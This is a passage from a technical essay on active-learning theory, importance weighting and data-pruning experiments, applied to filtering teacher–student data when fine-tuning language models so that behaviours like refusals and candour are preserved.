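The number of points an algorithm can skip depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this, the disagreement coefficient. Let the distance between two hypotheses be the share of points they classify differently, and let $B(h^*, r)$ be the set of hypotheses within distance $r$ of the best one, $h^*$. The coefficient is

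$$\theta = \sup_{r > 0} \frac{P[\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))]}{r}.$$

The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how much a group of nearly correct hypotheses disagree collectively, relative to how far each one is from the best. Thresholds within distance $r$ of the best can lie on either side of it, so together they disagree on at most a fraction $2r$ of the points, and $\theta = 2$. When $\theta$ is small and some hypothesis is perfect, the number of labels CAL needs to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for randomly chosen points. In Dasgupta's example, a binary search over thresholds needs about 20 labels where random sampling needs a million.

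The coefficient can also be very large. Dasgupta considers hypotheses that are positive inside an interval and negative elsewhere. Suppose the correct interval contains 1% of the points. An interval containing a different 0.1% would be wrong on only 1.1% of all points, and it could lie almost anywhere on the line. So for every point, at least two hypotheses within that distance of the correct one disagree about the label. Here $\theta$ is at least 100, and the algorithm can skip very little until it has found the interval.

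Rare misbehaviour may have a similar structure. Many possible models could each behave well on 99% of prompts and fail on a different 1%. Any two of them would agree on at least 98% of prompts, but there might be no prompt on which they all agreed.

Cohn and colleagues warned that, for a large neural network, the region of disagreement can cover everything until the network has learned its task well. For almost any prompt outside a language model's training data, some setting of its weights would fit the data and still give a bad answer. So CAL, applied strictly, would probably skip hardly any prompts. The gap filter, by contrast, dropped 81% of the 10,000 prompts in the hypothetical pool.

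### Dasgupta's four groups

Many practical active-learning methods do not keep track of a version space. They fit a single classifier, request labels for the points nearest its boundary, and repeat. Dasgupta shows how this can fail with an example in which the points form four groups along a line and each hypothesis is again a threshold. The groups, from left to right, are A to D:

| Group | Share of points | Correct label | Errors with threshold in the middle of C | Errors with threshold between A and B |
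|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Negative | 0% | 0% |
| B | 5% | Positive | 5% | 0% |
| C | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | 0% | 2.5% |
| D | 45% | Positive | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The method starts with a few random points, most of which will come from A and D. With ten points, the chance that none comes from B is about 60%. If none does, the first boundary falls in C, and the method requests labels only near it. It settles on the threshold in the middle of C, which has an error of 5%, twice the best possible. Requesting more labels does not help, because none of them will come from B, which the classifier confidently labels negative.

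The 2007 algorithm avoids this problem. After the same initial sample, it still keeps every threshold between A and D as a candidate. These thresholds disagree about B, so the algorithm requests labels there.

Cohn and colleagues had already found the same failure in a neural network. They trained it to recognize points inside either of two triangles, and treated outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. In one run, the initial sample contained no points from the right-hand triangle, and the network had still not found that triangle after ten rounds of requesting labels where it was uncertain. They explained that this method measures the uncertainty of one network, when it should measure whether all the networks that fit the data agree.

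### Missed clusters in real text

The same thing happens with news articles. In *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) call it the missed cluster effect. The documents relevant to a category often form several separate clusters, and an active learner that starts in one may never request a label from another. After 100 rounds of active learning on a collection of Reuters articles, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters.

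In one category, a classifier trained on all the labeled articles found 77% of the relevant ones, while one trained by active learning found only 54% after 200 rounds. The gap was easy to overlook because 83% of the articles the second classifier flagged were relevant. In another category, everything the active-learning classifier flagged was relevant, but it found only 6% of the relevant articles. Velipasaoglu and colleagues then restricted selection to articles containing words typical of those already labeled. The share of relevant articles found rose by about 5% on average, in relative terms, but the smallest categories did not benefit.

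*Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a related problem in which the biased training set that active learning produces makes it hard to tell from that set whether the classifier has learned a category at all. They gave evidence that no general and efficient method solves this. Developers have a similar problem if they measure a student's progress only on the prompts a gap filter kept, because a rising score on those prompts gives little information about the student's behaviour on the prompts the filter dropped.

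Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, trained a model to mark names of people and of cancers in text where cancers were far more common and no sentence contained both. When the 20 starting sentences contained neither, the model soon learned to recognize cancers but ignored people until it had received labels for almost 30,000 words and punctuation marks. Stopping earlier would have produced a model that performed reasonably well on cancers but had not learned about people at all.

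They also found that selecting whole sentences protects against the effect, because it brings in examples of the rarer kind of name by accident, which they call co-selection. In two ordinary text collections, between a quarter and a third of the sentences that mentioned the more common kind of name also mentioned the rarer kind. A gap filter keeps whole responses, so it should benefit too. A response kept because the teacher admitted a mistake will probably also be polite and truthful, so the student continues to practise politeness and truthfulness. Co-selection cannot preserve every behaviour, however, because a response that helps with a borderline request, for example, is not also an example of refusing a dangerous one.

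### Agreement between one student and one teacher

Cohn and colleagues decided which points to skip by training two deliberately different networks on the same labeled points. They pushed one to classify as few other points as possible as positive and the other as many as possible, then requested labels only where the two disagreed. The networks approximate opposite ends of the version space, so where they agree, the hypotheses in between probably agree as well. On a task about the safety of an electrical grid, networks trained on 2,500 random points had an error of 4.82%, compared with 4.21% for networks trained on 500 random points and 2,000 selected ones.

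A teacher and its student are not opposite extremes in this sense. They may have learned from much of the same data, and they can agree on a prompt where other models that fit the training examples would behave differently.

The developer still knows the right response to each dropped prompt, because the teacher has already answered every prompt in the pool. For the same reason, the gap filter avoids the original form of Dasgupta's trap. If the student misclassified group B, comparing it with a good teacher would reveal the error. But the developer loses the other half of the guarantee. In CAL, the labels the algorithm keeps rule out every hypothesis that would get a skipped point wrong, whereas the examples a gap filter keeps don't necessarily rule out a student that behaves badly on the dropped prompts.

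Running a gap filter on the four groups shows this. Suppose the student starts with its threshold in the middle of C, and the teacher always gives the correct label. The two disagree only on group B, so the filter keeps those points and drops the other 95%. Every kept example is positive, so a student that classified everything as positive would fit them perfectly but be wrong on 47.5% of all points. The filter dropped the group A examples that would have ruled this student out.

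Whether the student ends up there depends on how far training moves its threshold. If the threshold moves left only as far as necessary, it stops at the edge of B and the error falls to 2.5%, the lowest possible. If it overshoots and takes in a tenth of group A, the error rises to 7%, which is higher than before training.

A second round could undo the progress even without overshooting. With its threshold at the edge of B, the student gets the left half of C wrong. The filter then keeps only those points, all of them negative, and the smallest change that fits them returns the threshold to the middle of C. The error goes back to 5%, the student gets group B wrong again, and further rounds would repeat the cycle. Training on all the points would count the errors in both B and C, so the student could reach the better threshold and stay there.

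A single threshold cannot get both groups right, but a language model is far more flexible and might well learn both. Still, some values conflict, such as refusing dangerous requests and helping with ones that only sound dangerous. Repeated gap filtering could plausibly make a student alternate between being too strict and too lax, though probably less dramatically than in this example.

### The student's starting weights

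The four-group example also suggests why a gap filter may do less harm than the theory implies. CAL starts with no behaviour and relies entirely on its labels and the hypotheses available to it. With large training sets, Cohn and colleagues found it most efficient to retrain their networks from scratch whenever they added examples. A student in fine-tuning starts from weights that already produce the shared behaviour, and training adjusts them in small steps. In the example, a learner that started nearby and moved no further than necessary had an error of 2.5%, although the kept examples also allowed an error of 47.5%.

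This is a good reason to expect many shared behaviours to survive. But the starting weights do not constrain the student the way inferred labels constrain the 2007 algorithm. Ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise the student for changing its response to a dropped prompt, and updates meant to improve one behaviour alter weights that others also depend on. A student that agrees with its teacher on a prompt may therefore disagree after the next round of training. Experiments on forgetting are needed to measure how often that happens, because the theory covers only algorithms whose set of candidates keeps shrinking.

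The theory also treats a hypothesis as either right or wrong on each point, so two hypotheses that agree on a point have the same error there. A language model's training loss depends on probabilities, so two students that both pass the judge on a prompt can still differ in their loss on the teacher's response. Dropping the prompt therefore loses information, and Yan and colleagues' second condition does not hold.

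### Reusing the kept prompts

The prompts a gap filter keeps depend on which student it compared with the teacher. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, studied cases where one model selects the data and another trains on them. They argue that no selection method can work for every model that trains on the selected data, because each method undersamples some areas, and models that need examples from those areas would learn more from a random sample.

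This problem could easily arise if a company filters its alignment data against this year's student and saves the selection for next year's. The selection contains few plain refusals because this year's student did not need them. Next year's student will need them if it starts from a newly pre-trained model that has not learned to refuse. The company can avoid this by saving the full pool and rerunning the filter on the new student.

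Dasgupta's trap can also recur in its original form if the developer generates new prompts from the student's failures, as Lee and colleagues did for mathematics. Suppose a developer did this for values, starting with 100 random requests. If a situation accounts for 1% of all requests, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 would involve it. The student could then fail in that situation without the teacher ever writing a prompt about it, however many rounds followed.

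### A rule closer to the theory

The theory suggests a more cautious way to decide which prompts to drop. A developer could train several students on the kept prompts, with different random seeds and example orders, and test them on the dropped prompts. Dropping a prompt would be fairly safe if every student answered it well. If some answered it badly, the kept examples evidently did not determine that behaviour, and the developer could put the prompt back. A few students cannot represent every model that training might produce, but testing them would give better evidence than a single comparison made before training.

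## Correcting the bias with importance weights and random sampling

Testing trained students on the dropped prompts reveals damage only after it has happened. A developer can also guard against it by keeping a small random sample of the prompts on which student and teacher agree and giving each one more weight in training. Similarly, if a survey reaches one in 20 rural residents and one in five city residents, pollsters count each rural answer four times as much as each city answer.

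### Why dividing by the selection probability works

Suppose a pool has $N$ prompts and the student's loss on prompt $i$ is $\ell_i$. The developer keeps the prompt with a known chance $p_i$, its selection probability. Let $Q_i$ be 1 if the prompt is kept and 0 if not. Multiplying each kept loss by $1/p_i$, the importance weight, gives an estimate of the average loss:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{Q_i}{p_i}\,\ell_i.$$

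The average value of $Q_i$ over many random selections is $p_i$, so the two cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{L}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q_i]}{p_i}\,\ell_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i.$$

The result is the average loss over the whole pool, so the estimate is unbiased. A prompt with a selection probability of 0.05 is included in one selection in 20 on average, and counts 20 times when it is. The same cancellation applies to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the student. At any point in training, the weighted sample therefore has the same gradient, on average, as the full pool.

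The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the pool. If 40% of the pool is dangerous requests but real users rarely make them, the weights restore the pool's 40% share rather than the lower rate among real users.

### How importance weighted active learning sets the probabilities

Beygelzimer and colleagues built these weights into an active learner. Examples arrive one at a time, and the algorithm requests each label with probability $p_t$, storing it with a weight of $1/p_t$. It also maintains a set $H_t$ of candidate hypotheses, namely those whose weighted loss so far is close to the lowest. The selection probability is the largest difference in loss between any two candidates on the new example, over all its possible labels:

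$$p_t = \max_{f,\,g \,\in H_t,\; y} \big[\ell(f(x_t), y) - \ell(g(x_t), y)\big].$$

Losses lie between 0 and 1, so $p_t$ does too. If the largest difference is between a candidate with a loss of 0.9 and one with a loss of 0.2, the algorithm requests the label with probability 0.7 and gives it a weight of about 1.4. As poor candidates drop out, the rest agree more often and the algorithm requests fewer labels.

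Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a general guarantee for any way of setting the probabilities, provided that they never fall below some minimum $p_{\min} > 0$. After $T$ examples, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the weighted loss of every hypothesis in a finite set $H$ is within

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true loss. This margin shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, so the algorithm eventually finds the best hypothesis in the set. The minimum is necessary because without it the weights could grow without limit, and a single rare example could outweigh everything else.

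The margin is inversely proportional to $p_{\min}$. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is about 0.05 if the algorithm requests every label and 0.09 if $p_{\min}$ is 0.5. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.05, the margin is 0.92, which is too wide to be of much use for a loss between 0 and 1. Results are usually much better than this worst case.

For the rule above, Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that does not require a minimum $p_t$. Under this rule, $p_t$ is zero only if, for every possible label, all the remaining candidates have the same loss on the example, so skipping it is harmless. A gap filter does not keep a set of candidates, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

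The researchers also tested a simpler version that trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and left them unchanged. The selection probability was 0.1 plus 0.9 times the largest difference in loss between the trees. On five standard datasets, the final classifier was usually about as accurate as one trained on every label:

| Dataset | Labels requested | Error with requested labels | Error with all labels |
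|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| letter | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| pima | 68% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| spambase | 44% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| yeast | 82% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

A developer could adapt this recipe by replacing the disagreement between trees with the gap between teacher and student, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a minimum probability of 0.05, a prompt with a gap of 0.5 would be selected with probability $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5$, or about 0.53, and have a weight of 1.9. A prompt with no gap would be selected with probability 0.05 and have a weight of 20.

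### Weights for a fixed pool

In that algorithm, each example gets its own independent coin toss. A developer with a fixed pool might instead pick exactly $M$ of its $N$ examples, one at a time without replacement. Each pick then changes the probabilities for the remaining examples, so simple inverse-probability weights no longer give the right average. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth derived two estimates that do in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021).

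Let $\ell_m$ be the loss on the example picked at step $m$, and $q_m$ the probability of picking it at that step, given the earlier picks. The plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE, is

$$\tilde{R}_{\text{PURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{\ell_m}{N q_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_t\right).$$

The first term in each bracket estimates how much the examples still in the pool contribute to the full pool's average loss, and the second adds the contribution of those already picked. Each bracket is therefore an unbiased estimate on its own. But an early pick appears in more brackets than a late one, so it gets more weight. If a developer picks 50 of 100 examples completely at random, PURE gives the first a weight of 1.49 and the last a weight of 0.51, even though they differ only in the order they were picked.

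The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, corrects this imbalance. At step $m$, $N-m+1$ examples remain, so a purely random pick would give each of them a chance of $1/(N-m+1)$. Let $u_m$ be that chance divided by $q_m$. Then

$$\tilde{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = \frac{(N-M)\,u_m + (M-m)}{N-m}.$$

If every remaining example is equally likely to be picked next, $u_m$ is always 1 and so are all the weights. The weights are also all 1 if the developer uses the whole pool. If the developer picks 1,000 examples from 10,000, and the first pick had a twentieth of the chance it would have had under uniformly random selection, that pick's weight is about 18.

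Farquhar and colleagues first tested the weights by fitting a straight line to a pool of 101 points, five of which lay in an isolated cluster. Their selection method favoured points far from those already chosen, so it overrepresented unusual points. A line fitted to the selected points without weights was noticeably off, but with weights, even a few points gave nearly the same line as the whole pool.

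They then used a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify handwritten digits. They deliberately made the pool difficult by including 100 times as many zeros as nines and giving a tenth of the images random labels. Selection favoured hard images, so the unweighted average overestimated the loss of a network they had already trained. PURE and LURE removed this error, and their estimates varied no more between runs than the unweighted ones did.

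### Selection probabilities of zero

All these weights divide by the selection probability, so they are undefined for an example that has no chance of being selected. A hard threshold on disagreement gives zero probability to any prompt on which teacher and student always agree, and reweighting the kept examples cannot restore those prompts.

Farquhar and colleagues worked out the resulting error. If $I$ is the set of examples that the rule never picks and $r$ is the true average loss, then both estimators have an average value of

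$$r - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n \in I}\ell_n\right].$$

The loss that training minimizes leaves out the dropped examples. With a gap filter, this error is easy to overlook because the student handles most of the dropped prompts well. Suppose the loss is 1 when the student fails a prompt and 0 otherwise. If the student passes all the dropped prompts at the start, leaving them out causes no error at first. If training then makes it fail 240 of them, its true failure rate on the full pool of 10,000 prompts rises by 2.4 percentage points. The training loss does not include these failures, so nothing pushes the student to recover.

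The remedy is to give every prompt some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise following the usual rule. For a gap filter, the simplest version keeps every prompt above the threshold and each of the others with probability $\epsilon$.

Random noise in the responses or the judge's scores already gives many agreed prompts some chance of passing the threshold, but the developer does not know how large that chance is for each prompt. Calculating the right weight requires a known probability, which a deliberate coin toss provides.

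### The 10,000 prompts with a random sample added

In the hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts, the gap filter kept 80 of the 4,000 requests that the assistant should refuse. Suppose the developer now also keeps each agreed prompt with probability 0.05 and gives it a weight of 20. On average, this adds 196 of the 3,920 agreed refusals, and their total weight returns to $196 \times 20 = 3{,}920$. The same rule applies to the other behaviours:

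| Behaviour | Gap prompts (weight 1) | Agreed prompts kept (weight 20) | Total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 80 | 196 | 4,000 | 204 |
| Candour about mistakes | 600 | 120 | 3,000 | 185 |
| Help with borderline requests | 1,160 | 87 | 2,900 | 234 |
| Restraint with tools | 50 | 2 or 3 | About 100 | About 10 |

The training set now has about 2,300 examples, less than a quarter of the pool, but its weights reproduce the pool's original mix. The effective sample size is a standard rule of thumb for the information lost through unequal weights $w_i$. For the refusals, it is

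$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{4{,}000^2}{80 \times 1^2 + 196 \times 20^2} \approx 204.$$

The 276 weighted refusals therefore give about as much statistical precision as 204 equally weighted ones. The 196 agreed prompts carry 98% of the weight, so the 80 gap prompts add little.

This rule of thumb is too pessimistic before training because it assumes that the loss is unrelated to the weights. All of the student's failures are then among the 80 prompts that the developer was certain to keep, so the weighted data give its failure rate exactly. The estimate becomes uncertain once training changes the student. If the student starts to fail 6% of the agreed refusals, or 235 prompts, the sample should contain about 12 of them. By chance, the sample could easily contain 8 or 15, and the developer would then estimate 160 or 300 failures.

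Random sampling can work very badly for a rare behaviour such as restraint with tools. Two or three agreed examples would carry half of the behaviour's weight, and there is an 8% chance that the sample would contain none. The developer would do better to keep all 100 of these prompts, which adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

The random sample helps even without weights. Refusals make up 12% of the examples instead of 4%, and there are 4.5 examples of borderline help for each refusal instead of 14.5. The sample also restores plain requests for help with a crime, which the gap filter had almost eliminated.

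Full weights return the gap prompts to 19% of the total weight, their share of the pool. A developer who chose the gap filter to concentrate on the student's failures would lose that concentration and keep only the benefit of a smaller training set. A weight of 5 would be a compromise, giving gap prompts 48% of the total weight and refusals 27%. The estimate would no longer be unbiased for the pool, but the developer may not want the pool's mix.

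### The cost of large weights

A higher selection probability allows smaller weights and makes the training set more informative. For the 4,000 refusal prompts, the trade-off looks like this:

| Chance of keeping an agreed refusal | Weight | Agreed refusals kept | Effective sample size with the 80 gap prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 39 | 41 |
| 5% | 20 | 196 | 204 |
| 20% | 5 | 784 | 813 |
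| 50% | 2 | 1,960 | 2,020 |

Large weights also magnify the influence of unusual examples. Van Tulder and Loog demonstrated this with two dense clusters of points inside a sparse ring, where each point in the ring had the opposite label to the nearest cluster. With 1,000 points available, a classifier trained on a weighted active-learning selection had an error of 3.7%, against 2.3% for one trained on a random selection. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier had distorted the classifier. They had to tune the dataset carefully to produce this effect, and simpler classifiers did not show it. On real datasets, though, removing the weights improved accuracy in quite a few cases and reduced it in others.

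In alignment data, the outlier could be the teacher refusing a harmless question because it contains an alarming word. With a weight of 20, that mistake would count as much as 20 good examples of helping with borderline requests. The teacher and student also have no score gap on prompts they both fail, so a random sample of agreed prompts will include some of the teacher's bad responses. A developer should therefore remove prompts with low teacher scores before sampling, and could reasonably check all 196 sampled refusals by hand.

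Statisticians often limit large weights, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Yan and colleagues analysed a version that discards every example whose weight exceeds a limit, and they showed how to choose a limit that rises with the amount of data. In the 10,000-prompt example, a limit of 10 would discard all the sampled refusals and bring back the problem that sampling them was meant to solve. Capping their weights at 10 would be safer, since the refusals would keep half of their intended influence.

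Yan and colleagues also collected more labels for the kinds of examples underrepresented in earlier data. This is easy in distillation because the teacher's responses already exist. Raising the chance of keeping an agreed prompt from 5% to 20% would add about 1,200 examples to the training set.

### Weights in large neural networks

An unbiased training loss does not guarantee a better student. When Farquhar and colleagues used their weights to train models, linear regression improved, but the digit classifier became slightly less accurate on test images. With other datasets and types of network, results with the weights were similar to or slightly worse than results without them.

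They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low. Active learning selects unusually hard examples, which makes the training loss too high. Weights correct only the selection error, so the overfitting error remains. They expect weights to be more useful when there is little overfitting or the data are highly imbalanced. The gap-filtered data are highly imbalanced, which is a reason to use weights. But fine-tuning a very large student on a few thousand examples could cause overfitting, which would limit how much the weights help.

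Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a different limit. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most had no noticeable effect. When the researchers took a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, the votes for different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

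The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. A simple model has to make some mistakes, and the weights determine which ones, but they have no such role in a network that makes no mistakes on its training data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained mathematically why the effect fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that in a training run of limited length, the effect depends partly on how the weights change the margin, the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary.

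Alignment fine-tuning usually stops long before this point. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the influence of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Weights on alignment data would therefore probably still have an effect at the end of a normal run, though its size would depend on the run's length. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

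Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples had a more lasting effect than changing their weights. When they deleted images of one class, the network predicted the other class more often, and reweighting did not restore the balance. This suggests that 196 refusals with a weight of 20 may not fully replace 3,920 different ones. Repeating each of the 196 refusals 20 times would not help either, since it has the same effect on the average loss as a weight of 20. If a developer can collect more distinct examples, that is likely to work better than increasing the weights.

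Neither study trained a model to write responses or measured anything like honesty or refusal, so it remains unclear how well importance weights preserve a language model's values.

### Quotas and clusters

A quota is a simpler way to prevent a behaviour from disappearing. The developer sorts the prompts by behaviour and requires a minimum number from each. Krishnan, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Sampling Bias and Improving Robustness in Active Learning*, did something similar with images. In each round, they took the same number of images from every predicted class, choosing those least similar to the training images already in that class. On three datasets, their selections were more evenly balanced across classes than those of the other methods they tested, and accuracy remained high.

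They measured imbalance with a score that is 0 if all classes are equally common and 1 if only one is present:

$$1 - \frac{H}{H_{\text{balanced}}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k} s_k \log s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the share of examples in class $k$ and $H_{\text{balanced}}$ is the value of $H$ with equal shares. For the four behaviours in the 10,000-prompt example, the score is 0.18 for the full pool and 0.36 for the prompts that the gap filter keeps. A developer could calculate this score before training as a quick warning. It would not detect a change within a behaviour, such as the loss of plain requests from the refusal prompts.

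Suppose the developer requires at least 500 prompts for each behaviour, or all of them if the pool has fewer. The developer would add 420 agreed refusals to the 80 with a gap and keep all 100 prompts about tools. But the 600 candour prompts with a gap meet the quota, so the student would still see no examples of the candour it has already mastered. A separate quota for agreed prompts would fix this. The developer should also choose those prompts at random, because picking the most unusual ones, as Krishnan and colleagues did, would again exclude the plain cases.

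Quotas avoid large weights, but they protect only the behaviours that a developer has thought to list. Clustering can help with the rest by grouping similar prompts automatically. In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008), Sanjoy Dasgupta and Daniel Hsu arrange the unlabeled data in a tree that divides one large cluster into progressively smaller ones. The algorithm requests labels for random points within the clusters. If a cluster's labels are mostly the same, it gives all the cluster's points the majority label. If they are mixed, it splits the cluster and samples from the parts. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the whole dataset.

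The method chooses points at random within each cluster, so their labels are an unbiased sample of that cluster. It therefore avoids the failure in Dasgupta's four-group example, where the learner never sampled away from its first boundary. For a gap filter, the developer could group prompts by meaning and keep a few randomly chosen agreed prompts from every cluster. This would protect some behaviours that nobody had named.

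However, prompts in the same cluster do not always call for the same behaviour. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is close in topic to a request for instructions on making a toxic gas, so both could fall into the same cluster, although the assistant should answer the first and refuse the second. A few random prompts from that cluster might all be of one kind.

### Measuring the trained student

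Importance weights are more reliable when a developer uses them to test a student that has finished training. The student no longer changes, so the weights' effect cannot fade as training continues. If the test prompts are new to the student, there is also no overfitting error for the selection bias to cancel. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for this kind of testing.

Suppose the developer has a separate test pool with the same makeup as the training pool. Before training, the student did worse than the teacher on 18.9% of its prompts. The developer now tests the trained student on 200 of those prompts and 200 of the others, chosen at random. It fails 30% of the first set and 3% of the second. The unweighted failure rate is 16.5%, which would suggest that training achieved little. Weighting each set by its share of the pool gives

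$$0.189 \times 30\% + 0.811 \times 3\% \approx 8.1\%.$$

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, used LURE to choose individual test examples. Ideally, each example's chance of selection would be proportional to the model's loss on it, but the loss is unknown until the example is labeled. They therefore estimated the loss with a second model, called a surrogate, and gave every example a minimum chance of selection in case the surrogate was wrong. To match the precision of random testing, this method needed about a quarter as many labels on simpler image datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

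The surrogate had to differ from the model under test. When Kossen and colleagues selected clothing images on which the network being tested had low confidence, the estimates were worse than with random selection, probably because the network was often confidently wrong. A random forest, a much simpler classifier, made a better surrogate. A student's confidence may likewise be a poor guide to its failures, and a teacher that fails on the same inputs would not help much.

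In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models on classification tasks such as detecting hate speech. They used disagreement to choose test examples rather than training examples, favouring those on which the surrogate's predictions differed most from those of the model under test. Their estimates typically had 25% to 50% less error than those from random testing, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a model ten times larger. The method did poorly in one case where many of the test labels were wrong. A mislabeled example can produce a high loss where the surrogate predicted a low one, and such an example also has a large weight.

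Free-text responses are harder to test than class labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to these responses. It decides where to test more based on how much a surrogate model's answers vary in meaning. The method needed on average 22.9% fewer expert labels than random testing for the same precision.

These methods estimate an average well, but they can easily miss a rare failure. If the student fails on one in 1,000 of the prompts where it used to match the teacher, a random sample of 200 of those prompts has an 82% chance of containing no failures. For a behaviour where a single failure would be serious, the developer needs a larger sample or tests aimed at that behaviour.

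### Selected data and a different student

Weights make it somewhat safer to reuse a selection for another student, because they restore the pool's mix whichever student the developer trains. But they do not restore the examples that were left out, so a new student that has not learned to refuse would have only the 196 sampled refusals to learn from, instead of 3,920.

Van Tulder and Loog tested this problem with points along a line. Most of the points lay in two large clusters in the middle, with a tiny cluster at each end containing 1% of them. A linear classifier selected the data, and since no single boundary could classify the tiny clusters correctly, it chose few points from them. A more flexible classifier could have learned those clusters, but at small sample sizes it did worse with the weighted selection than with a random sample.

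They also looked for conditions that would always make reuse safe. The model that selects the data must be able to represent everything the second model can, and both must have the same best solution. Even these conditions are not sufficient when data are limited. A developer's next student would often fail the first condition because it is larger than the current one and can learn distinctions that the current one cannot.

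## What experiments on discarding training data have found

A developer needs to know how much data a selection can leave out before it has to be corrected with importance weights or quotas. Researchers have tested this by scoring every training example, discarding some, and measuring how well a model trained on the rest performs. The early experiments mostly used images. Since 2025 several have used language models, and their results agree less with one another than those of the image experiments.

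### Forgetting counts and error scores

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, in which a network classifies an image correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it comes up in training. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), a harder version of MNIST with every image's pixels shuffled in the same way, and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They then discarded images, starting with those the network had forgotten least often, and trained a new network from scratch on the rest.

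| Dataset | Images never forgotten | Share discarded with little or no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |

On CIFAR-10, discarding 35% of the images this way lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, but accuracy fell quickly when the researchers discarded images at random.

The images the network never forgot were typical, such as a plane against a clear sky, while those it kept forgetting were often ambiguous or unusual. Toneva and colleagues compare the forgettable images to support vectors, the examples nearest a classifier's boundary, which determine where the boundary lies. A network that classifies the forgettable images correctly will usually classify the typical ones correctly too.

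In another experiment, one network trained alternately on 5,000 never-forgotten images and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once. It forgot very few of the never-forgotten images while training on the forgettable ones, but many more of the forgettable images when training on the never-forgotten ones. Training on hard examples thus mostly preserved what the network had learned from easy ones, which is encouraging for behaviours that student and teacher already share. However, both sets of images came from the same task, whereas a gap filter can remove almost every example of a behaviour, such as plain refusals.

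The choice of which hard cases to keep also matters. Toneva and colleagues kept hard images on both sides of each boundary, including many that the network usually classified correctly. A gap filter keeps only prompts that the student gets wrong. As in Dasgupta's four-group example, these prompts may all lie on one side of the boundary and let it move too far. A developer could follow the image experiments more closely by also keeping prompts that the student only just passes, such as a dangerous request that it refuses in 12 attempts out of 16.

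Counting forgetting events requires a long training run. Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, found a score that works after a few passes through the data:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = \lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2,$$

where $p(x)$ lists the network's probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.14, and one that gives it 0.1 scores about 1.27. Averaging this score over several networks, they could discard the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improve accuracy.

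*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also proposed a score based on the size of the gradient and claimed that this score would work even before training began. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed most of the paper's results but not that one. It also examined how closely the untrained network's score follows the overall magnitude of an image's pixel values. A score can evidently rank examples by something other than their value for training, so a developer should check any score against random selection.

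Mislabeled examples also tend to get high scores. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, the mislabeled images were forgotten most, and none of them was in the never-forgotten group. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, likewise found that methods favouring high-loss examples did worse on noisy or corrupted data. In a gap filter, the teacher's and the judge's mistakes are the equivalent of wrong labels.

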